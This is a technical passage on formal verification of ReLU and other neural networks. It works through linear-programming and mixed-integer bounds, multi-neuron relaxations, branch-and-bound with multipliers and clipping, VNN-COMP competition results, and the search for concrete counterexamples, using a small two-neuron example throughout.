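On a graph of y against z, these inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states that the triangle is the strongest convex description of a single ReLU when only its input range is known. The linear program combines one triangle per unstable neuron with the equations for the weighted sums, and a standard solver finds its exact minimum.

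In the example, the program minimises y₁ − y₂. At a given x, the smallest y₁ in the first triangle is the larger of 0 and x, and the largest y₂ in the second triangle is 0.25(x + 1). Their difference is lowest at x = 0, where y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.25, which gives a bound of −0.25. In the real network, the second neuron's input at x = 0 is −0.5, so its output is 0 and the program's worst case is not a counterexample.

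This is the same bound that the best slope gave. The linear function from back-substitution stays below y₁ − y₂ everywhere in the triangles, so no choice of slope can give a bound above the program's minimum. By linear programming duality, the best slopes reach this minimum exactly if both calculations use the same ranges for the hidden neurons. Tuning the slopes can give a higher bound than the program if it also tightens those ranges.

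Computing bounds with linear programs takes much longer than bound propagation. It requires solving two programs per hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, or up to 200 for the cruise controller. Zhang and colleagues found linear programming orders of magnitude slower than CROWN on small networks. Li and colleagues add that linear programming solvers make little use of the parallel hardware on which bound propagation runs fast.

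The program keeps more information than intervals do because it requires both neurons to use the same x. But it lets each neuron's output lie anywhere in its own triangle, regardless of where the other outputs lie. The triangle is already the tightest convex shape for a single neuron.

### The exact mixed-integer encoding

To remove the impossible behaviours altogether, the encoding has to require each neuron to be either on or off. Bunel and colleagues use an encoding that adds a binary variable δ for each unstable neuron:

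y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

When δ = 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. When δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second gives y = z, so the neuron is on. The encoding keeps all of the neuron's possible behaviour provided that l and u are valid bounds, because too narrow a range would exclude values the neuron can take.

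The example has two binary variables and so four patterns:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Values of x | Lowest f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Off | On | None | – |

The last pattern would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 at once. The minimum over the other three is 0, which proves f ≥ −0.1.

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding becomes a linear program again. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* proves that the pairs (z, y) allowed by this program form exactly the triangle. In the triangle program's solution, δ₂ = 0.5, so the second neuron is neither on nor off. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxation and splits on variables with fractional values, as Land and Doig's method does.

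In the worst case the solver has to go through 2ᵏ patterns for k unstable neurons. Stable neurons need no binary variable, so bounds that are quick to compute can greatly shrink the exact problem. If they show that 80 of the cruise controller's 100 neurons are stable over some box, the number of patterns falls from about 10³⁰ to about a million.

Exact solving works well up to a certain network size. Gowal and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, ten minutes per image and used the linear program when time ran out. If that was also inconclusive, they counted the image as open to attack, so their published error rates may be too high. Ferrari and colleagues compared their own branch-and-bound tool with ERAN, which combines a partial mixed-integer encoding with tight relaxations. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, ERAN proved 73.2 per cent of the test images robust,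 which was every image that attacks had not broken, and the branch-and-bound tool proved 71.0 per cent. On a larger digit network, ERAN proved 0.5 per cent and the branch-and-bound tool 19.2 per cent.

### Bounding several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that link the inputs and outputs of several neurons. In the example, x − 0.5 is always less than x, so the second neuron's output can never exceed the first's:

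y₂ ≤ y₁.

The triangle program's solution, with y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.25, violates this inequality. Adding the inequality raises the program's minimum from −0.25 to 0, which proves the specification without binary variables.

The improvement is possible because the neurons share an input. If their inputs could vary independently over [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5], the two triangles together would be the smallest convex set, so a joint inequality would add nothing. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) works out the smallest convex set exactly for two ReLUs that share an input.

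To use such an inequality in back-substitution, Ferrari and colleagues multiply it by a number γ ≥ 0 and add it to the output. In the example they would bound f + γ(y₂ − y₁) instead of f. Since y₂ − y₁ is never positive, the new expression never exceeds f, and any lower bound on it is also valid for f. It equals (1 − γ)(y₁ − y₂), so for γ between 0 and 1 the best slope gives

f ≥ −0.25(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.6 the bound is −0.1, which is just enough, and with γ = 1 it is 0. The tool tunes γ and the slopes together by gradient steps, and an imperfect choice again makes the bound looser but still valid.

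Ferrari and colleagues tested the joint inequalities on two networks that classify small colour images. The networks have the same architecture, but the second was trained with stronger regularisation, which tends to make a network easier to verify. Without any splitting, the joint inequalities raised the share of images proved robust on the first network from 30 to 39 per cent, and the average time per image rose from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. On the second network, the share rose from 58 to 61 per cent and the time from 0.7 to 4.1 seconds.

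The joint inequalities make each bound much slower to compute, but they cut the number of subproblems in branch-and-bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With the same rule for choosing splits, the share of images verified on the first network rose from 42 to 47 per cent, and the average time fell from 247 to 213 seconds. The test used only 100 images per network, so each percentage point is one image.

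Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation by finding joint inequalities for only two or three neurons at a time. They pick neurons whose on or off state has a large estimated effect on the output, much as a branch-and-bound tool picks a neuron to split. They then fix the left-hand side of an inequality, such as y₂ − y₁ in y₂ − y₁ ≤ d, and find a valid d by bounding that expression separately for each on-off pattern of the chosen neurons and taking the largest bound. In the example, the largest values of y₂ − y₁ for the three possible patterns are 0, 0 and −0.5, so d = 0.

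The work grows quickly with the number of neurons chosen, because k neurons give 3ᵏ − 2k − 1 combinations of signs to try on the left-hand side. That is 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The rest of the network stays relaxed, so d is usually not the best possible value. It is in the two-neuron example, but only because trying every pattern there solves the whole problem.

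Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and ran it on 344 questions about whether small changes to an image of a digit could move a network's outputs by more than a set amount. They compared it with DeepPoly, a single-neuron method similar to CROWN, and with a version that computes joint inequalities for nearly all the neurons. The table gives the number of questions each settled within 235 minutes. (A leaky ReLU passes on a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero.)

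| Network | Questions | DeepPoly | Two or three neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

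The partial method settled 49 per cent more questions than DeepPoly, but 65 of the 99 extra ones came from a single network. On another network, the two methods settled the same number. The average times were 619 seconds for the partial method, 751 for DeepPoly and 4,622 for the full version. Each average covers only the questions that method settled, so the times aren't directly comparable. The full version is Shmuel and Katz's own implementation, so its poor total is weak evidence about tools built for joint inequalities, such as that of Ferrari and colleagues. Despite that total, the full version settled all 36 questions on the network with products, where the partial method settled 29.

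All three versions used DeepPoly once the search began to split, because repeating the joint calculation in every region would have taken too long. The whole gain therefore came from better bounds before the first split.

### Lipschitz constants for a whole network

A Lipschitz constant K for the network also gives a bound and is quick to compute. In the maximum norm, a layer can stretch distances by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights, and a ReLU never stretches them. The product of the layers' largest row sums is therefore a valid K. In the example, the largest row sum is 1 for the first layer and |1| + |−1| = 2 for the second, so K = 2. The output at the centre of the range is 0 and the radius is 1, so the lower bound is −2. Even the smallest valid constant, 1, would give a lower bound of only −1.

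The product is loose because it ignores the signs of the weights and assumes that every layer stretches distances as much as it can at the same time. It also doesn't get tighter on a small region, even though many neurons may be stable there. Fast-Lip, one of the methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, instead bounds how fast the network's output can change within the region under study. On a seven-layer image classifier, the change per pixel Fast-Lip could prove harmless was still about 20 times smaller than CROWN's.

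### Activations other than ReLU

Back-substitution works for any operation with a known line above it and another below it. The sigmoid and tanh functions, two common smooth activations, curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Where the function curves upwards, the chord between the ends of the input range lies above it and any tangent lies below. The reverse is true where it curves downwards. If the range includes both parts, Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line from the left end of the curve, tangent to the right-hand part, and the lower line from the right end, tangent to the left-hand part. They find the points of tangency by binary search. In their tests, this took about 20 per cent longer than bounding ReLUs.

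Products need lines too, because they occur in equations of motion and in larger architectures such as transformers. If p ≥ l_p and q ≥ l_q, then (p − l_p)(q − l_q) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

pq ≥ l_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·l_q.

The other ends of the ranges give a second lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe has such rules for products, division, square roots, sines and many other operations, so it can bound a policy and its environment in one calculation. The air drag in the cruise-control equations, 0.0001v², is an easy case. For speeds between 30 and 32 m/s,

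62v − 961 ≤ v² ≤ 62v − 960.

The two lines are 1 apart, and the drag term multiplies this gap by 0.0001, so it adds an uncertainty of only 0.0001 to the rate at which the acceleration changes.

Smooth activations such as sine can't be divided into a finite number of straight pieces, as a ReLU can, so the mixed-integer encoding has no direct equivalent for them. Linear bounds alone can also be very weak for these functions. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) raised the share of cases proved from 4 to 60 per cent on a network with four layers of 100 sine units by splitting the units' input ranges at well-chosen points.

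## Tightening the bounds by splitting

In the two-neuron example, the best bound from any single-neuron relaxation was −0.25, which was too loose to prove f ≥ −0.1. Reaching the true minimum of 0 required a joint inequality or an exact solver. Branch-and-bound can also reach this minimum with bounds that are quick to compute, by splitting either the inputs or the neurons.

### Input splits and neuron splits

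An input split cuts the input box in half along one dimension. The neurons' ranges usually narrow in each half, so some unstable neurons become stable and the lines bounding the others fit more closely.

A neuron split creates two branches from one unstable neuron, one where it is on (z ≥ 0) and one where it is off (z ≤ 0). In each branch, the neuron's output is an exact linear function of its input, so it needs no relaxation. Each branch covers only the part of the input box where z has the required sign, and that part usually isn't a box.

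Input splits work best on networks with few inputs. Halving every input range once makes 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for one that takes a small colour image, which has 3,072 input numbers. Halving the range of only one pixel avoids this but barely changes the bounds. The computation needed for neuron splits depends instead on the number of unstable neurons. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, therefore split the inputs of small aircraft and control networks, and the neurons of image classifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe two other tools that use both kinds of split. PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

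### Enforcing a split with a multiplier

Split the first neuron of the example at x = 0. In the branch x ≥ 0 it is on, so its output is exactly x. If the second neuron keeps its old range of [−1.5, 0.5], its upper line is still 0.25x + 0.25, and

f(x) ≥ x − (0.25x + 0.25) = 0.75x − 0.25.

The last step of back-substitution minimises this over the original box, [−1, 1], and gives −1. That bound is valid but looser than the −0.25 from before the split. The minimum is at x = −1, which is outside this branch. The calculation used the fact that the neuron is on, but not that x must then be at least 0.

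β-CROWN (2021) puts the missing fact back. Since x ≥ 0 in this branch, −βx is never positive for any β ≥ 0, and adding it can only lower the expression:

f(x) ≥ (0.75 − β)x − 0.25.

The minimum over [−1, 1] is now −0.25 − |0.75 − β|. It is highest at β = 0.75, where the bound is −0.25. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so a tool can tune the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps, as Ferrari and colleagues tune the multiplier on a joint inequality. In a deep network, each split neuron has its own β. When the backward calculation reaches that neuron's layer, it subtracts βz if the neuron is on and adds βz if it is off, which adds very little computation.

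The bound of −0.25 still doesn't prove the specification. The remaining error comes from the second neuron's input range, which was computed before the split. Recomputing the range for x between 0 and 1 gives [−0.5, 0.5], so the neuron's upper line is 0.5x. Then f(x) ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is at least 0. In the other branch, x ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and the second neuron's input lies in [−1.5, −0.5], so it is also off and f = 0. Both branches have a lower bound of 0, which proves the specification with two leaves.

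On a large network, recomputing the ranges for every subproblem usually takes too long. Zhou and colleagues explain that existing tools compute the hidden ranges once, at the start, and then tune only the final bound, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, they report that a full recalculation can take 10 seconds per subproblem. At that rate, a million subproblems processed one at a time would take nearly four months.

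### Why fixing every neuron is enough

A search that never recomputes ranges can still finish the example by splitting the second neuron too. Its four leaves are the same on-off patterns as in the mixed-integer encoding, but the bounds are computed with multipliers instead of a solver. If both neurons are on or both are off, f is constant and needs no multiplier. If only the first is on, f = x, and the multiplier β = 1 on the constraint x ≥ 0 cancels x and gives a bound of 0.

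The multipliers also show that the fourth leaf, with only the second neuron on, is impossible. On this leaf, f = 0.5 − x. We add β₁x to f for the constraint x ≤ 0 and β₂(0.5 − x) for x ≥ 0.5. Setting β₁ = 1 + β₂ cancels x and leaves the bound 0.5(1 + β₂). This bound grows without limit as β₂ grows, which can only happen if the leaf is empty.

The same reasoning covers any ReLU network. Once a search has fixed every neuron as on or off, the output is a linear function of the input and the neurons' states are linear constraints, so a linear program finds the exact minimum without relaxation. A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2ᵏ such cases. The method is therefore complete, assuming exact arithmetic: a search that keeps splitting must end in a proof or a counterexample. It finishes even when the smallest margin is exactly 0, whereas splitting boxes might then go on forever.

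The search is complete only if it enforces the split constraints. Without a multiplier to enforce them, the leaf where only the first neuron is on has the bound −1, because the calculation minimises f = x over all of [−1, 1]. No neurons would remain to split, so the search could not tighten this bound enough to prove the property.

Earlier exact methods use the same case analysis. Reluplex (2017) extends the simplex algorithm, the classic way to solve linear programs. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and first looks for values that satisfy only the linear constraints. If a neuron's values break the rule y = max(0, z), it corrects one of them and then repairs any linear constraints this change violates. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after correcting that neuron several times. A mixed-integer solver makes the same split when it sets a neuron's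 binary variable δ to 0 or 1. The newer tools differ from both mainly because they bound each branch with linear bound propagation instead of a linear program.

### Choosing what to split

In the example, splitting the second neuron first proves the specification with two leaves, without multipliers or new ranges. When that neuron is on, f ≥ αx − (x − 0.5), and the slope α = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.5. When it is off, f ≥ αx, and α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0. Splitting the first neuron, also with the old ranges, left both branches with a lower bound of −0.25.

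A search could find the better choice by computing the bounds of both branches for every candidate neuron. This is called strong branching, and for a network with thousands of unstable neurons it would take far more time than the splits save. BaBSR, the rule of Bunel and colleagues, instead estimates the improvement from numbers that the backward calculation has already produced. One part of its score is the constant that each neuron's line contributes to the bound. In the example, the first neuron has a positive weight, so the calculation uses its lower line, which passes through the origin and contributes nothing. The second neuron's upper line contributes −0.25, the whole shortfall of the best bound, so the score is higher for the second neuron, which is the better choice.

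This kind of estimate leaves out most of what happens in the other layers. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* trains a network on the choices made by strong branching, to approach its quality without its computation.

GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' method for sine, sigmoid and other smooth units, splits a unit's input at a point s, with z ≤ s in one branch and z ≥ s in the other. The best s depends on the function, and may be near the bend for a sigmoid but elsewhere for a product of two variables. GenBaB therefore computes good split points in advance for many input ranges and looks them up during the search. To choose which unit to split, it redraws the bounding lines for each candidate unit separately and combines them with stored bounds on earlier layers. This estimates the effect of a split more closely than BaBSR does, without a complete backward pass.

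### Cuts from finished branches

A proof in one branch can help in others. Suppose the search has proved that no failure occurs when neurons 3 and 12 are on and neuron 7 is off. In terms of the binary variables δ from the mixed-integer encoding, any remaining failure must satisfy

δ₃ + (1 − δ₇) + δ₁₂ ≤ 2.

An inequality like this is a cutting plane. It excludes real behaviours of the network, but only ones that the search has already shown to be harmless. If the proof still works without fixing neuron 12, the shorter cut δ₃ + (1 − δ₇) ≤ 1 is also valid and excludes twice as many patterns. BICCOS (2024) infers cuts from finished branches, then shortens them where possible. The earlier GCP-CROWN takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver. Both enforce a cut with a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for a split. NeuralSAT, a tool modelled on solvers for logical formulas, records a logical clause that prevents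 later branches from repeating a failed combination of neuron states.

The benefit varies widely. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on a small image classifier called CNN-A-Mix, BICCOS raised the share of images proved robust from 42 to 48 per cent, while the average time per proved image rose from 4 to 9 seconds. On a set of larger networks that sort images into 100 classes, it raised the number of proofs only from 119 to 121.

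### Clipping regions with bounds already computed

A bound that fails on a whole region may still be good enough on part of it. In the example, CROWN's default slope, α = 1, gave the poor bound −1. That bound came from the line 0.75x − 0.25, which is at least −0.1 wherever x ≥ 0.2, so the specification is already proved there. Only [−1, 0.2] is left, and the second neuron is always off on that range, so f = ReLU(x) ≥ 0. This proof needs no split. The tuned slope, α = 0.25, gave the best bound, but its line is flat at −0.25, which is too low to prove the specification at any x.

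Clip-and-Verify applies this idea at every step of the search. Each bound on the output is a linear function of the input, and the region where that function is high enough needs no further search. Each neuron split also implies a linear constraint on the inputs. The tool has already computed these functions, so the constraints take little extra computation, and it uses them in two ways.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that still contains every point satisfying a constraint, using one short formula per input. The tool then recomputes the hidden neurons' ranges by evaluating their stored linear bounds over the smaller box, without another backward pass. This took 0.3 seconds on the network where a full recalculation took 10 seconds. Because the result must be a box, relaxed clipping sometimes removes nothing. On the unit square, for example, the constraint x₁ +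 x₂ ≤ 1 rules out half of the area, but no smaller box contains the other half.

Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and uses it to tighten each neuron's range directly. The task is to minimise a linear function a·x + c over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact minimum is the largest value, over all β ≥ 0, of

D(β) = (a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh.

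This turns a problem with many inputs into a search for one number. D is made of straight pieces and has a single peak, so we only need to check β = 0 and the points where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero. For the function 0.75x − 0.25 in the branch x ≥ 0, the only such point is β = 0.75, the multiplier found above. For the second neuron's input, x − 0.5, the same formula gives β = 1 and a new lower end of −0.5, the same as recomputing the range gave.

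With several constraints, the tool adjusts one multiplier at a time, so the result may fall short of the exact minimum but is still a valid bound. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with Gurobi stopped after ten iterations. The errors were similar, but a round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi.

The next table shows the effect on two benchmarks where the search splits inputs. ACAS Xu contains aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and NN4Sys contains networks for databases and video streaming. "Reordered" means the tool clips each half after a split instead of the parent before the split. The times are totals over all the instances proved.

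| Method | ACAS Xu subproblems | ACAS Xu time | NN4Sys subproblems | NN4Sys time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 7.15 million | 281 s | 4.44 million | 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 3.12 million | 151 s | 2.69 million | 1,194 s |
| Relaxed clipping, reordered | 2.56 million | 150 s | 2.30 million | 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 1.53 million | 169 s | 2.14 million | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on NN4Sys it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping. The counts are better evidence than the times, because the times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition and perhaps from different hardware. The largest reduction in subproblems, 96 per cent, was on a benchmark about the stability of controllers. On a harder stability problem, which used a model of a flying drone, the search with complete clipping finished in 22 hours after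 1.1 billion subproblems, while the search without clipping hadn't finished after three days.

Clipping also helps when the search splits neurons, though less dramatically. These are the numbers of image-classifier instances proved:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
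| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

The upper limit excludes instances with a known failure. On cifar100-2024, even the best combination left 37 instances with neither a proof nor a known failure.

### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

ACAS Xu is the oldest widely used benchmark in the field, and Reluplex was built to verify it. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Researchers check four of the benchmark's ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances.

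Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some instances never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per instance. In 2025, three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) each solved all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. In the tests of Zhou and colleagues, a proof took about 1.1 seconds on average and about 18,000 subproblems.

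Some of this speed comes from newer hardware. But nnenum ran without a graphics processor and still solved every instance within the limit, so better algorithms must account for a good part of it.

### What the competitions show

VNN-COMP is the yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks. Teams propose benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

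The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, and seven tools completed it. The 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks and 13 tools. The organisers presented its results on 24 July 2026. The table shows the regular-track results of six leading tools. The 2025 scores allow for small rounding errors in counterexamples.

| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2025 solved (of 2,699) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | 2026 solved (of 3,373) |
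|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,600.0 | 95% | 2,344.0 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,218.5 | 77% | 1,813.6 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,360.1 | 90% | 1,725.5 | 78% |
| NNV | 697.3 | 40% | 1,149.5 | 59% |
| CORA | 954.6 | 69% | 1,055.5 | 53% |

α,β-CROWN combines most of the techniques above: tuned slopes, multipliers, cuts, GenBaB and, since 2025, clipping. With the allowance for rounding, it came first or joint first on every regular benchmark that year. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, is a newcomer. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it. They list one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a new tool called Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

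The 2026 results also roughly show how much splitting matters. SuperSimple, which one of the organisers wrote as a baseline, runs a gradient attack and then CROWN with tuned slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and gave 14 wrong answers. Even so, a tool that bounds the whole region only once could not find most of the proofs.

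The solved share of 95 per cent overstates how close the problem is to being solved. In 2025, 40 per cent of the regular instances came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, along with every instance of eleven other benchmarks. Nearly all the unsolved instances were on image classifiers. It solved 87.5 per cent of tinyimagenet, 85 per cent of a benchmark from the CORA team and 64.5 per cent of cifar100. The team behind cifar100 had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample. The teams also choose their own tools' settings, sometimes separately for each benchmark, so a new user may not get the same results.

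The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances on a network with 138 million parameters. Some of those instances allow changes to only a few pixels, so few neurons can switch between active and inactive. It solved 62.5 per cent of the instances on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The ReluSplitter benchmark includes networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the instances in that benchmark, and the next best tool solved 35 per cent.

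Rounding errors can make it unclear which tool is right. In 2025, the organisers first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the specification with no tolerance for error when they reran it. Under that rule, NNV ranked first on cifar100 with 190 proofs among 200 instances. But the organisers also credited α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples on the same instances, so at least 19 had both a proof and a counterexample. When the organisers allowed an error of 10⁻⁶, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its cifar100 score fell from 100 to 0. Since 2026, a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance still earns points but no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof.

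For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University proposed a benchmark built around cases that remain hard. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 searches timed out. For one kind of classifier, making the network wider raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent. But it also raised the share of timeouts from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent and lowered the share of images classified correctly and proved robust from 66 to 60 per cent.

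## Finding concrete failures during the search

A search that splits regions to raise L can also look for concrete failures to lower U. One real failure ends a yes-or-no search, however many regions are still open.

In a search for the worst value, a lower incumbent allows more pruning, so the algorithm in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* rechecks all open regions each time the incumbent improves.

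A poor incumbent can keep the search from finishing. A certified lower bound never exceeds the true margin, so the search can't prune a region that contains a case worse than the incumbent by more than the tolerance. For the earlier margin x² − 0.5x + 0.1, an incumbent at x = 0.5 has a margin of 0.1. Every x between 0 and 0.5 has a lower margin, so the search can discard almost none of that range until it finds a better incumbent.

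### Where candidates come from

The simplest candidate counterexamples are random points and the centres of regions. Gradient attacks usually find points with lower margins, and many tools run one before they start splitting regions. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) starts with a 40-step gradient attack and then tests more candidates during the search.

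Some of those candidates come from the relaxation. Solving it gives an input at which it reaches its minimum, and running the real network on that input takes very little time. For example, if the earlier two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) must now satisfy f(x) ≤ 0.4, the margin is 0.4 − f(x). The triangle relaxation reaches its minimum of −0.35 at x = 0.5. The real output there is 0.5, so the real margin is −0.1 and the search has found a failure.

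When a policy acts over many steps, an attack can exploit how small errors build up. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, attacked a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. The attack adds a small error to the pole angle that the policy observes at each step. Using a linear approximation of the policy, they calculated how each error affects the final angle, then set each one to its upper or lower limit so that all the errors push the final angle in the same direction.

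This attack moved the pole by up to 0.44 degrees with errors of at most 0.07 degrees. Random errors of the same size never moved it by more than about 0.07 degrees in a million steps. The designed errors excite a resonance, while random ones mostly cancel out. The comparison used a linearised model of the cart and pole, so the deviation may differ under the full equations of motion.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) had already used learning to choose test cases for agents. They trained a model on the failures of weaker versions of an agent to predict which situations would make the final version fail.

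### Spurious counterexamples

The relaxation's minimum can violate the specification at a point where the real network satisfies it. For the original requirement, f ≥ −0.1, the triangle relaxation gave −0.25 at x = 0, but the real network outputs 0 there. Such a point is a spurious counterexample, which *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls a false alarm. The usual response is to split the region. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same procedure, in which only a real counterexample ends the search.

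To tell the two apart, the tool runs the real system on the candidate input and discards everything else the relaxation computed. At x = 0, this replay gives a margin of 0.1, which may still improve the incumbent but doesn't show that the rest of the region is safe.

For a closed loop, the tool has to replay the whole run. With the braking car, it keeps only the starting positions and speeds and lets the network choose all 50 commands. If the case includes disturbances or an opponent's moves, the replay has to use those too.

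An input that makes the neural network fail on its own can also be impossible in the closed loop. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) gives an example with Sage, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over a network. A gradient attack on Sage's 69 inputs can raise the delivery rate and the packet loss together, to values that imply heavy losses on an uncongested link, a combination no real link produces. Attacking the link conditions instead, and running the whole system, rules out such cases.

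### Confirming a failing run

Sasaki and colleagues explain that CORA uses reachability analysis to recheck a run that failed in simulation. This analysis computes sets that are certain to contain the true state at each moment.

Suppose a simulation of the braking car gives a lowest margin of −0.02 m. If the sets bound the true margin at that moment between −0.03 and −0.01 m, the failure is real. If the bounds are −0.05 and 0.01 m, the tool needs a more precise calculation. These sets start from a single state instead of a whole box, so they usually stay much narrower than the sets needed for a proof. JuliaReach, another tool in the competition, skips the ordinary simulation and uses sets from the start.

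Some specifications require the system to reach a target. In one benchmark, a rotating arm has to steady a cart on a spring, and the cart must enter a given range of positions and speeds within five seconds. The search can confirm a failure only if the sets stay outside that range for the full five seconds, whereas a safe-distance requirement is violated if the distance is too short at any moment.

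### Regions where every case fails

An "unsafe" verdict on a region usually means that the region contains at least one failure. To prove that every case in the region fails, a tool needs a negative upper bound on the largest margin m there. It can compute an upper bound by finding a lower bound on −m and negating it. The incumbent isn't enough because it is an upper bound only on the smallest margin.

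With bounds in both directions, a search can map the failures. For the requirement f ≤ 0.4, halving the undecided regions gives this map:

| Range of x | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4 | All pass |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.4 | All pass |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.025 to 0.15 | All pass |
| 0.375 to 0.4375 | −0.0375 to 0.025 | Undecided |
| 0.4375 to 0.5 | −0.1 to −0.0375 | All fail |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.1 | All fail |

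This proves that failures fill between 28.1 and 31.3 per cent of the range; the true share is 30 per cent. An engineer could use such a map to keep a system out of conditions where it fails.

Each further cut halves the undecided part, but some of it always remains around x = 0.4, where the margin is exactly 0. With more inputs, the border between passing and failing cases is a surface, and covering it takes many more boxes. For the braking car's four starting values, dividing each range into 100 parts could leave about 100³, or a million, undecided boxes along the border. Mapping the passing and failing cases can therefore take far more work than finding a single counterexample.

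### Which region to open next

Opening the region with the lowest bound first is a good way to raise L, but it tends to produce a wide, shallow search tree. The lowest bounds often come from large regions with loose relaxations, whose minima are likely to be spurious. A search that goes deep will soon reach regions where most neurons are fixed and the relaxation is nearly exact, so a negative minimum there is more likely to be a real failure.

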